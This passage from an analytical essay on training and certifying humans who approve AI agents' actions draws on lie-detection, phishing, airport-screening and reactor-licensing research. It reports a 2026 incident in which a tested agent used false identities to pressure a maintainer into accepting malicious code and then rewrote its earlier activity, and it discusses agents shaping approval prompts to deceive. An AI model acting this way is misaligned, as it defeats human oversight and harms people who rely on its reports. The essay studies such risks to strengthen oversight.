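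This result is encouraging for any course that shows people what they missed, but the improvement can't be attributed to the feedback alone, because everyone received it and there was no comparison group. By the second round, everyone had also had more practice with the agent, the software and this type of task. The tasks varied widely in difficulty too, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the researchers varied which set came first and the improvement remained after they adjusted for the individual tasks. They still list learning, the choice of tasks and the tasks' position in the session as possible causes.

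Besides showing people their mistakes, the feedback revealed that the study contained hidden defects. One participant who had failed a task despite feeling confident said this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The defect also came at the same point in both rounds, so an observant person could have guessed where to look. Expecting a defect is useful when one task in three contains one, but an approver who goes back to ordinary work, where almost every request is harmless, will soon stop expecting one.

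Other experiments have looked at feedback more directly, though mostly at how it changes people's reliance on AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance to the assistant's accuracy within a few rounds. But *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* found that people's trust in an automated system did not follow changes in its reliability, even when they got immediate feedback on their own performance. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail. Feedback may leave a person's opinion of the AI unchanged, shift it too little, or shift it without changing how much they rely on the AI.

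Relying less on an AI is also different from spotting its errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment with 577 people in which those who had seen a tool make more mistakes were willing to pay less to use it. That is sensible, but an approver usually can't decline to use the agent and has to decide which of its requests to refuse.

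Approvers seldom learn how their decisions turned out, so employers would have to provide that feedback through a simulator or test cases planted in ordinary work.

### Which training has support

An employer who wants to train approvers now should start with people who know the work and have them practise on realistic approval prompts, some of them harmful. Trainees should then be shown what they missed. The spacecraft experiments suggest that the course should cover each type of failure separately, such as a deletion aimed at the wrong database, a file sent to the wrong recipient, or a command that does more than its description says. The course should also include plenty of harmless requests and track how often trainees refuse them. Training on accidental errors may not prepare approvers for an agent that deliberately deceives them.

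*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends that doctors train on simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice and make their own assessment before they look at the AI's. The review does not test either recommendation.

It is unclear how often people should repeat such a course, because researchers measured the benefits in these experiments for only minutes or hours, while a certificate usually lasts for years. If alertness fades after a run of correct results, short, frequent practice would make more sense than one long course, and a client could learn very little from the date on a certificate.

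There is even less basis for a minimum standard, and a regulator that set a pass mark today would have to guess. Rheault et al. (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, call human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in their field. They list as an open question how familiar with AI a person must be to oversee it meaningfully.

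A fairly small trial could start to answer that question. Researchers would randomly assign approvers to practice with failures, a general AI course, or no training, then plant one harmful command in each person's ordinary work several weeks later. Suppose untrained people catch 13.6% of such commands, as Anthropic's testers did. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a course that doubles that rate, the researchers would need about 135 people in each group, or roughly 400 in all, which is less than half the size of Anthropic's experiment.

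## Can people be trained to detect deception?

In laboratory experiments, training makes people slightly better at detecting lies. Courses that teach staff to spot fraudulent emails or mismatched faces have produced small gains at best, even when nearly all the trainees thought they had improved. These results apply only partly to AI agents, because an approver can often check an agent's claims against records, while participants judging lies in an experiment usually have only the statement.

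### Why deception is harder to catch than error

Deception here means output shaped to make someone believe something false, whether or not the agent has anything like a human intention to lie. The problem for the approver is that the agent has made the request look acceptable.

If the agent that asks to delete expired trial accounts has confused them with paying customers' accounts, the mistake will probably leave traces. The command might match 4,000 records at a company that has only ever had 600 trials, or the explanation might mention a table of subscriptions. Some honest mistakes also look plausible, such as code that passes its checks but ignores refunds, but the agent isn't trying to hide them. A deceptive agent would have a reason to leave out the details that could expose it. It also writes both the description in the approval prompt and the answers to the approver's questions,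 so asking more questions may only produce more text from the same unreliable source.

Practice with an agent's unintentional mistakes may therefore prepare approvers poorly for detecting deception. In the spacecraft experiments, students who had practised with missed alarms were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Deception differs from an ordinary error at least as much as a wrong diagnosis differs from a missed alarm, and it can change form once approvers learn to recognise it.

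### Lies between people

Untrained people are barely better than chance at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without any help. *In their own words*, an article about fraud victims, summarises the results. People were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

Those figures mean people disbelieved 39% of true statements. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 0.20, compared with 1.04 for the approver in the first worked example. People also tend to assume others are telling the truth, which is sensible when most people are. An approver whose agent is nearly always harmless has an equally good reason to trust it.

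*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 experiments that compared trained people with an untrained group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 63% of untrained people. Gains were larger in published experiments than in unpublished ones, so the true effect may be smaller.

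Eleven of the experiments gave separate results for lies and truths. In those experiments, training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations. It improved the recognition of truths by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

The trainees probably did get better at telling lies from truths, because their recognition of truths did not fall on average. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have disbelieved more truths. For example, someone with a d′ of 0.20 who became suspicious enough to catch 60% of lies would also disbelieve about 52% of truths. But courses that taught the signs of a truthful account improved only the recognition of truths, which suggests that part of the effect was a bias towards whichever verdict the course had emphasised.

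Similar concerns apply to "inoculation", which means warning people about misinformation before they encounter it. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites recent studies in which inoculation may have made people more inclined to judge any statement false. A course full of stories about scheming agents could have the same effect on approvers.

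How much training helps depends heavily on what the course teaches. Hauch and colleagues found larger gains from teaching people to analyse what a speaker says than from teaching them to watch body language or listen to tone of voice. Telling people whether each judgement was right helped only a little. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a course on fleeting facial expressions, a bogus course or no course, and the people who took the real course did not outperform the others. The more useful lessons, those about words, are also more relevant to AI agents, which have no face to watch.

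Even teaching people which verbal signs are reliable has limits. In the experiment reported in *I Told You So!* (2026), people who knew more about these signs were modestly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies. The article suggests looking beyond such signs, for example by asking questions whose answers can be checked against independent evidence.

### Fraudulent emails at a hospital system

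A phishing email is disguised as a routine message to get the reader to click a harmful link. It resembles a deceptive approval prompt more closely than a spoken lie does, because it arrives during other work and a single click can cause harm.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health, a large US health system. The organisation randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails about once a month. Employees who clicked the link saw an error page if they were in the control group and a training page if they were in one of the other four. Depending on the group, the training was either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the email the employee had just received.

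Across the ten emails in the trial, the trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's (about 12.0% versus 13.8%). The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, and hundreds who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth.

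Interactive training looked better than the other formats. Among employees assigned to it, those who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. Completing a static page brought no such benefit, and each additional static page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

People chose whether to finish, so the 19% may reflect the kind of person who finishes. Ho and colleagues think some of it is a real effect of the training, because conscientiousness alone should also have helped people who finished the static pages. That argument is only partly convincing, because finishing a static page meant clicking a button at the bottom, while finishing an interactive session meant answering every question, which probably required more conscientiousness. Comparing the groups as the health system originally assigned them avoids this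 problem, and the advantage nearly disappears. Average click rates for the four formats ranged only from 11.9% to 12.2%.

Most employees hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The trial therefore measures how well this training works as employers usually deliver it, but we can infer little from it about what people could learn if they paid attention.

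Making the course compulsory does not appear to solve this. UC San Diego Health had a compulsory annual security course, and employees who had taken it recently were no less likely to click on a phishing link than those who had taken it long before. This could also happen if the benefit of the course never faded, but that is unlikely, because in several earlier studies people's scores on security tests fell back to their old level within four or five months.

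The trial also counted only clicks on fraudulent emails, not how often employees ignored genuine ones, so even the small improvement might reflect extra caution rather than better detection. In an earlier trial by Lain and colleagues, people who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning them about the consequences of failing again. Most of the training's benefit may have come from reminding people that phishing exists.

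The most relevant finding for approvers may be that the training could do little to offset a well-chosen email. An agent that makes many requests may need only one careless approval, just as an attacker who emails a thousand employees needs only one to click.

### Comparing faces: training or talent?

Staff who check passports or search for suspects often have to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Many organisations accept attendance at a training course as evidence that someone can do this, and courts accept training as evidence of expertise. Face comparison is therefore a useful warning that a certificate might not show whether an approver can do the job.

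In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 11 professional courses and tested four of them. They measured trainees' accuracy before and after each course and compared the change with that of people who had taken an unrelated or ineffective course.

| Course | Who took it | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | No improvement on any of three tests |
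| Half-day course in person | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | No improvement on any of three tests |
| Three-day course in person | 32 staff of a UK police service | Small improvement on two tests, none on realistic casework |

The staff on the half-day course had worked in face comparison for seven years on average. After the course, 93% believed it had made them more accurate.

The three-day course taught a slow, feature-by-feature method that forensic specialists use. Trainees improved on a standard test with clear photographs, but not on a test with the kind of images they would see at work, such as a police photograph paired with a blurred security-camera picture. On the second test, they scored 72% after the course, and the comparison group scored 71%. Approvers could likewise do well on a course's clear examples without getting better at reviewing real actions.

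Forensic specialists outperform novices, but Towler and colleagues could not determine why. The specialists may have started with more talent or learned from years of mentoring and feedback. Ordinary passport and border staff, who seldom get either mentoring or feedback, do not improve with years on the job. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when fakes are rare. It recommends that training include practice and feedback on both false documents and false identities.

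Towler and colleagues advise organisations to consider alternatives to training. Other researchers have achieved substantial gains by recruiting people who are naturally good with faces, by pooling several people's judgements and by combining people with face recognition software. For the EU AI Act's two-person rule on biometric matches, the evidence supports having a second person better than it supports training the reviewers.

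Selecting people by ability works only if they differ reliably in that ability. People differ a lot in how well they compare faces, but hardly at all in how well they detect lies, according to the research summarised in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*. More trusting people believe more statements, both true and false, but are no less accurate at detecting lies.

An employer could easily mistake luck for talent. Suppose 100 people each judge ten statements, all with the same 54% chance of getting each one right. About nine of them will get at least eight right. If the employer appointed those nine as lie detectors, they would probably fall back to 54% on the next ten.

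It is not clear whether deceptive requests from agents are more like faces or lies in this respect. Skilled programmers found more of an agent's hidden defects, but those defects were unintentional. A database administrator may be good at finding a wrong deletion and still accept a well-written false reason for it.

### A reviewer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, recently had to deal with deception by an agent outside a laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026 with several models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

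In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

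AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it described the margin between failure and success in several cases as narrow because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI also cautions that the test conditions partly enabled the behaviour, and that it cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

The case shows that a person can stop a deceptive agent, including one that applies social pressure, but not how often people would. It also isn't evidence for training in particular, because the institute did not report what training the maintainer had.

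The maintainer also had some advantages over a typical approver. People who run public software projects expect strangers to send them bad code, and they can read the code. An approver usually gets requests from a tool they chose, for a task they want finished. The institute discovered the problem through security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving a test system, rather than by reading the agent's explanations. The staff then looked at what the agent had been doing.

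### How much carries over to AI agents

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell when an AI system is lying. Visitors to an Italian-language science festival played a game in which they questioned two chatbots about a fictional incident, such as the theft of banking passwords. They knew that exactly one chatbot was allowed to lie, and they could ask each one up to four questions.

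Players picked the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 games (56.6%), where guessing would give 50%. Chance could shift that figure by about five percentage points either way. Choosing between two candidates is easier than judging one alone. After the standard adjustment for this, the players' d′ is about 0.24, close to the 0.20 for people judging human liars.

Players who asked more questions did not do clearly better. Players who directly accused a chatbot were right less often (50.6%) than those who did not (60.2%). The accusation may have given the chatbot a chance to deny it convincingly, or these players may have already made up their minds.

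Yet the deceptive chatbot's answers did differ from the truthful one's. It used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful chatbot, and it asked the player a question three times as often. A simple statistical model that used these differences, along with answer length and ellipses, identified the deceptive chatbot 75.6% of the time.

These signs may be a poor basis for training approvers, because they come from one model, GPT-4.1, under one set of instructions. Another model might show different signs or none. Worse, hedging is often what an approver should want. An honest agent that is unsure whether some accounts have expired should say so, and an approver taught to distrust hedging might refuse its request while allowing a confident but false one.

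Candussio and colleagues showed players the answer at the end of each game, which they see as a way to learn, but they did not compare trained players with untrained ones. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) came closer to an approver's work by giving freelance developers insecure AI assistance on a password-storage task, but it tested security prompts, warnings and published guidelines rather than a course. Neither experiment shows whether training would help people spot an agent's deception.

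The studies of liars, emails and faces are only suggestive evidence about whether approvers can be trained to detect deception, because approvers can check different things and encounter deception more or less often than the people studied.

| Task | What the person can check | How common deception or mismatches are |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a statement in a lie-detection experiment | Usually only the statement | Usually about half of the statements |
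| Reading email in the phishing trial | The sender, the link, or a colleague | About one simulated email a month |
| Comparing faces in the course tests | Two photographs | Usually half of the pairs |
| Questioning chatbots in *RogueAI* | Only the chatbots' answers | One of the two chatbots |
| Approving an agent's action | Often the records, files and logs | Unknown, but probably rare |

The results on human liars apply best when the approver has only the agent's own words to judge by. A person reading an agent's reasons for a deletion is in much the same position as the festival players, and training in how to judge those reasons would probably achieve little. The phishing trial is a better guide to attention. Approvers who click through prompts are likely to click through a training page too. The face-comparison results apply least, because matching photographs is a specialised visual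 skill. However, the trainees' misplaced confidence is a problem for any course that relies on people's own reports of what they have learned.

Approvers who can check the records have an advantage that none of these courses used. Training could teach them to check the records before they read the agent's explanation. An approver who counted the matching accounts first could see that 4,000 records is far too many without having to decide whether the agent was honest.

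This approach follows from the weakness of lie detection, but researchers would still need to test whether it works with real approvers. It also requires records the agent cannot alter. The agent in the AISI case rewrote its own earlier activity once someone questioned it, so an approver who relied on that history would have been checking one of the agent's claims against another.

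## How could an approver's competence be tested?

An approver can let a harmful action through because they don't know it is harmful, or because they have stopped paying attention. An exam can measure knowledge fairly well, but attention only shows during ordinary work. Airport security tries to measure both in its screeners.

### How airports test screeners

US law requires airport screeners to complete 40 hours of classroom training, 60 hours of training on the job and certification tests before they screen anyone. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for the checkpoints, then retrains screeners every year and reviews whether each one can still carry out the procedures. It also sends undercover testers through with banned items. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress,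 describes these measures.

Many airports also test screeners all year with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener gets immediate feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that EU rules lead many airports to set a minimum detection rate. Screeners who fall below it must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work. An employer could do much the same with approval prompts.

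A pass mark can be hard to enforce when many people fail. In June 2006, 501 of the 830 officers at Orlando International Airport failed the projected-image test, according to AviationPros' *Orlando Airport Security Fails to Detect Dangerous Items* (2006). An airport would struggle to retrain 60% of its officers at once, and a company whose approvers failed at that rate would be tempted to lower the pass mark.

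### Does practice help screeners?

Well-designed training can improve detection. At one European airport, 97 screeners spent about 20 minutes a week on a computer course that chose harder images as they improved, while 112 colleagues spent about the same time on a conventional course. After three months, the first group was about one standard deviation ahead in d′, which measures how well people tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, separately from how readily they call a bag dangerous. The conventional group had not improved even after six months. Results at a second airport were very similar, although the conventional course there helped a little.

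The exam ran on the same software as the better course, which may have given that course's group a small advantage. Even so, a certificate that recorded only hours of training would not have distinguished between the two groups.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which screeners needed initial training to reach high detection rates and regular practice to maintain them. But practice may not carry over to unfamiliar items. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes an experiment in which 16 young adults learned to find knives in X-rayed luggage, then lost the advantage when researchers changed the size of the knives. The European course did help with new objects, but they were similar in shape to the ones in the course.

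An exam should include items that candidates have never practised on. For example, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* tested 124 certified screeners on 128 images. Half the images contained a prohibited item, and none of those items came from the airport's training system.

Training may not provide all the ability an approver needs. Hofer and Schwaninger expected knowledge of what prohibited items look like to depend heavily on training, but they link coping with a cluttered or rotated image to aptitude. Similarly, some candidates may learn every rule about deletions and still struggle to follow a long command.

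### What rarity does to a good score

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching for rare targets. Each comparison set a condition where 40–60% of images contained a target against one where 1–30% did. When targets were rarer, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish images with targets from those without did not change consistently.

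Such a shift could make an exam score misleading. Suppose an approver catches 80% of harmful requests in an exam and refuses 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.49. At work, where nearly all requests are harmless, they become more reluctant to refuse, and refuse only 1% of harmless ones. Their catch rate falls to about 56%, even though they can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones equally well.

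Harmful requests may make up far less than 1% of what real approvers see, and people seem to get worse at detecting targets that rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at finding the rarest items.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them, but only if they received feedback. Repeated confirmation that there was nothing to find probably taught them to expect nothing. Employers should therefore give feedback mainly on seeded requests and avoid congratulating approvers on every harmless request.

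### What undercover tests found

ABC News reported in 2015 that TSA screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. In one, screeners stopped the tester after an alarm went off but didn't find the fake explosive taped to the tester's back. Two years later, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source familiar with a new classified report whether the failure rate was 80%, and the source replied, "You are in the ballpark" (*TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*).

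By contrast, screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied detected 88% of projected images. The figures come from different countries and different tasks, since some searches were for items under a person's clothes and others were for items in X-ray images. Still, they are a reason for caution about inferring the security of a whole checkpoint from a high detection rate for projected images.

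The undercover failures had causes besides the screeners. At a U.S. House hearing, a member quoted the Inspector General as blaming technology, procedures and human error for the 2015 results. Fortune (2017) reported a similar mix of causes for the later tests. A seeded test of approvers could have the same problem. If the prompt hides the name of the database, a missed deletion may be due more to the prompt than to the approver.

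An organisation can also produce flattering results without meaning to. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared undercover tests run by local airport staff with tests of the same scenarios run by a headquarters team. At checkpoints, the local staff recorded higher detection rates in all three six-month periods. When GAO's auditors observed both kinds of test, screeners passed every local test but failed many of the headquarters tests.

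One screener told the auditors that colleagues often recognised a local test because the testers always used the same bag. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. A separate TSA team now starts its tests at several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because word spreads quickly. It also discards results from officers who have already encountered the same test item.

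The TSA's testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not treating the procedure as important. GAO found that headquarters testers often chose one of these causes by default after ruling out the others. An employer could get better evidence of why an approver missed a problem in a request by showing them the request again when they have no other work to do. If they now see the problem immediately, another course on recognising bad deletions will probably not help much.

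### Reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests reactor operators on something much closer to their whole job. Anyone who operates the controls of a commercial reactor needs a licence for that plant. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test, in which examiners question them about the plant's equipment and watch them handle faults on a simulator. To stay qualified, licensed operators must take an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years.

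The simulator is the most useful part of this model for testing approvers. Examiners can use it to stage a fault that an operator might never see in a career, and watch what the candidate checks before acting. The exam is also specific to one plant, so it can cover the valves and alarms that the operator will use.

The evidence that this system makes reactors safer is mostly indirect. Every US operator has to qualify, so nobody can compare licensed crews with unlicensed ones, and serious accidents are too rare to show whether crews with better exam results have fewer of them. The operators on duty during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 were licensed, but they misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. Their simulator training had never included the conditions they faced.

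Simulator training and exams became more demanding after the accident, but control rooms, emergency procedures and management also changed, so we can't tell how much of the later improvement in safety came from the exams. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the reactor exams are sensible but largely unproven.

### Two ways to train an air-defence crew

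*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles, and both can either fire automatically or wait for a person to act. The technology is similar, but the two services have trained people to use it quite differently.

The Army told Patriot crews to use automatic mode by default, and critics said their training relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator acting as an approver had very little time to decide and confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target.

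In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people, even though the Navy preferred human decisions and had several qualified sailors identify each contact. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

CSET concludes that an organisation's training and doctrine can create or reduce automation bias, and that neither the Army's approach nor the Navy's prevents every accident. The Patriot case suggests that drilling people to respond quickly teaches them to confirm the system's recommendations. CSET's evidence that Navy sailors learned to doubt their equipment is weaker than it looks, because the manual it quotes dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown.

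The comparison can't show which approach is safer. The accidents took place 15 years apart, in different wars, and CSET gives no figures for how many mistaken attacks each service's crews prevented. *Machine Failing* (2024) offers another explanation, attributing military accidents, including these, to flaws in how the services buy and develop software. An operator's exam would not have corrected one Patriot failure the paper describes, in which the system lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but they had not made it a priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

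Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* emphasises how rare real threats can be. In the first 30 days of the 2003 war, Patriot crews might have expected to counter nine missile attacks, while there were 41,000 aircraft flights. If the system had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, crews would have seen 41 false targets and nine real ones. Judgement training would help under those conditions, but a better way of identifying friendly aircraft might help more.

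### A test for approvers

Suppose a company wants to test the people who approve its database agent's actions. Each candidate works with the agent in a copy of the company's systems and answers 330 approval requests, 30 of which are harmful. The candidate can query the records and read the logs, as they could at work. They also have a task to finish and a deadline, because almost anyone will read prompts carefully when they have nothing else to do.

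The harmful requests should cover different kinds of failure, with six examples of each:

- a command aimed at the wrong database
- a deletion that matches far too many records
- a file addressed to the wrong recipient
- a command that does more than its description says
- a request for access that the task doesn't need

Some should come with a convincing but false explanation, and some should differ from anything in the training course.

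The planted requests also have to fit the work around them. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners judged 600 projected images and rated 34% as containing a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. A typical complaint was a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with a weapon added to loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with a weapon added to a bag. An approver would just as easily spot a planted command to erase an entire server during a routine spreadsheet job.

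The test needs a limit on false alarms, or a candidate could pass by refusing everything. The company might allow 15 refusals among the 300 harmless requests, which is 5%. Someone who refuses 3% of harmless requests in the long run would stay within that limit about 98% of the time. Someone who had simply become suspicious and refused 21.6% of harmless requests would turn down about 65 and fail. Some of the harmless requests should look alarming, such as a request to delete an expendable test copy, because otherwise the limit would be too easy to meet.

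Most of the harmful requests should appear after the first 50 prompts, because people in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer of them as sessions went on. Putting half early and half late would hide this decline. A candidate with a 90% chance of catching each early one and a 50% chance of catching each late one would still catch at least 21 of the 30 more than half the time.

### How many harmful requests does it need?

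Luck matters a great deal in a short test. If a candidate has the same chance *p* of catching each of *n* harmful requests, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of catching at least *m* of them is:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of *n*. The table gives the results for two candidates with true catch rates of 50% and 80%.

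| Harmful requests | Pass mark | Chance of passing at a 50% catch rate | Chance of passing at an 80% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 68% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 88% |
| 30 | 21 | 2% | 94% |
| 30 | 24 | Less than 0.1% | 61% |

A test with ten harmful requests and a pass mark of eight fails most of the weaker candidates, but also about a third of the stronger ones. Lowering the pass mark to seven lets many more weaker candidates through. With 30 requests and a pass mark of 21, few weaker candidates pass and few stronger ones fail.

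A longer test doesn't help the stronger candidate if the pass mark stays at 80%. With a mark of 24 out of 30, 39% of people whose true catch rate is 80% would fail, because a little bad luck is enough to put them below the mark. An employer who wants approvers with an 80% catch rate should set the mark somewhat below 80% and use more requests.

Allowing retakes makes any test easier to pass by luck. With three attempts, the chance that someone with a 50% catch rate passes rises from 5% to about 16% on the short test, and from 2% to about 6% on the long one.

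The share of certificates that go to weak approvers also depends on how many of the candidates are weak. Suppose that 100 of a firm's 1,000 candidates are strong approvers, who catch 80% of harmful requests, and the other 900 are weak ones, who catch 50%. On the short test with a pass mark of eight, about 68 strong candidates and 49 weak ones would pass, so 42% of the certificates would go to weak approvers. On the long test with a pass mark of 21, about 94 strong candidates and 19 weak ones would pass, which would lower that figure to 17%.

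A total score can also hide a serious gap. A candidate who catches everything except files sent to the wrong recipient scores 24 out of 30 and passes. The employer could also require at least three catches out of six for each kind of failure. That rule would fail about 90% of candidates who catch only a fifth of the failures of one kind. On its own, it would also fail about 8% of people who catch 80% of every kind.

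These calculations slightly overstate how informative the test is, because real decisions aren't fully independent. Someone who doesn't think to check the database name will probably miss all six requests that depend on it. Thirty varied requests therefore give more information than thirty nearly identical ones.

At 30 seconds per request, the full test takes two and three-quarter hours. A version with ten harmful requests and 100 harmless ones takes 55 minutes. For 1,000 approvers, the full test would take about 1,800 more working hours than the shorter one, not counting the work of writing and checking the requests. It would take 90 harmful requests to make three versions of the full test, so that people who resit don't see the same material.

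No exam could be long enough to make harmful requests as rare as they are at work. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, a candidate would have to review about 60,000 to see 30 harmful ones, which would take 600 working days at 100 requests a day. An exam can test whether someone can recognise harmful requests, but the employer has to measure whether they stay attentive on the job. If the employer planted one harmful test request in every 100, it would have 30 results per approver in about six weeks.

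### People behave differently when tested

Candidates will be more careful in an exam than they are at work, so a pass may only show what an approver can do at their best. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people found more targets when they knew a camera was recording them.

Failing the test is still informative, because someone who misses half the harmful requests while trying to pass is unlikely to catch more of them on a busy day at work. The employer can then use seeded requests to see how the people who passed behave in ordinary work. Approvers should know that their employer does this, but not when.

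Such tests are easier to hide than an airport's test bag because software can put a different request in each approver's queue and, as in Anthropic's experiment, change only the text on the screen. Someone outside the approvers' department should choose the requests and calculate the results, because a manager who wants good results may make the test easy to recognise.

### Seeded requests make harm more common

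If one in 2,000 requests is normally harmful, adding one harmful test request to every 100 makes harmful requests about 20 times as common. Approvers may become more alert as a result, and their scores would then overstate how well they would do without the test requests.

The simplest reply is to keep seeding permanently, so that people are tested under the conditions in which they work. The extra alertness is then a benefit. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for target letters that appeared in a small share of displays, and mixed in 50 more displays that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68% to about 76%. Their last experiment suggests that people did better because they expected more targets, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain.

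But people got better at finding only the kinds of target that the researchers seeded. In an experiment with two target letters, they did not get better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. An employer who seeds only bad deletions may not help approvers notice misdirected files. When the researchers seeded targets in these two experiments, one display in four was an extra one. The rate proposed here is one in 100, so the gain at work might be smaller.

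Seeding could also make people refuse too often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. False alarms stayed very low in Becker and colleagues' experiments, but an employer should check both detection and false alarms.

Having a second person review each action may catch errors as well as inserting test cases with known answers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Test cases would still measure each person's performance.

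### Test content goes out of date

An agent can change several times in a year, so a test written in January may describe failures the agent no longer makes and leave out new ones. Approvers also talk to each other about the questions, so some may know them before they take the test.

CSET uses the Boeing 737 Max to show how a qualification can become inadequate when the machine changes. Boeing added software that could affect how the aircraft handled, but did not communicate the change well, so qualified pilots hadn't learned enough about the new system. Two crashes killed 346 people. CSET recommends that organisations and governments consider requalification suited to the technology, as well as clear communication about upgrades.

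Approvers should renew their certificates after significant changes to the agent, as well as at regular intervals. A new model, access to payments or a redesigned prompt could each require a new check, but a minor correction would not. The certificate should name the agent and the kinds of request it covers, so that a manager can tell when it no longer applies.

After a change, the employer could give each approver ten new harmful requests that reflect it, mixed into ordinary work, instead of repeating the full exam every time. Ten results are too few to judge one person reliably, but 50 approvers would produce 500 decisions, enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within about four percentage points if the requests are varied. If the rate has dropped, everyone can practise on the new failures and retake the full exam.

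The best source of new questions is probably the employer's near misses, since they show what the current agent does wrong. Questions about general habits, such as counting the affected records before a deletion, will stay valid longer than questions about one product's menus. The employer should retire a question once many people have seen it, and budget for replacements from the start.

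## When would a licence be worth its cost?

An employer that would lose heavily from a bad approval already has a reason to train and test its approvers. A legal requirement matters mainly when other people would bear the loss, or when the employer underestimates its own. Even then, the requirement is worthwhile only if it makes people better at deciding what to approve. In the United States, one occupational licensing rule saved lives, but another mostly kept people out of the profession.

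### Who pays for a bad approval

Suppose an approver lets an agent delete the records of 600 customers. The company loses some business, but the customers may lose years of data, and they had no say in who approved the command. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it.

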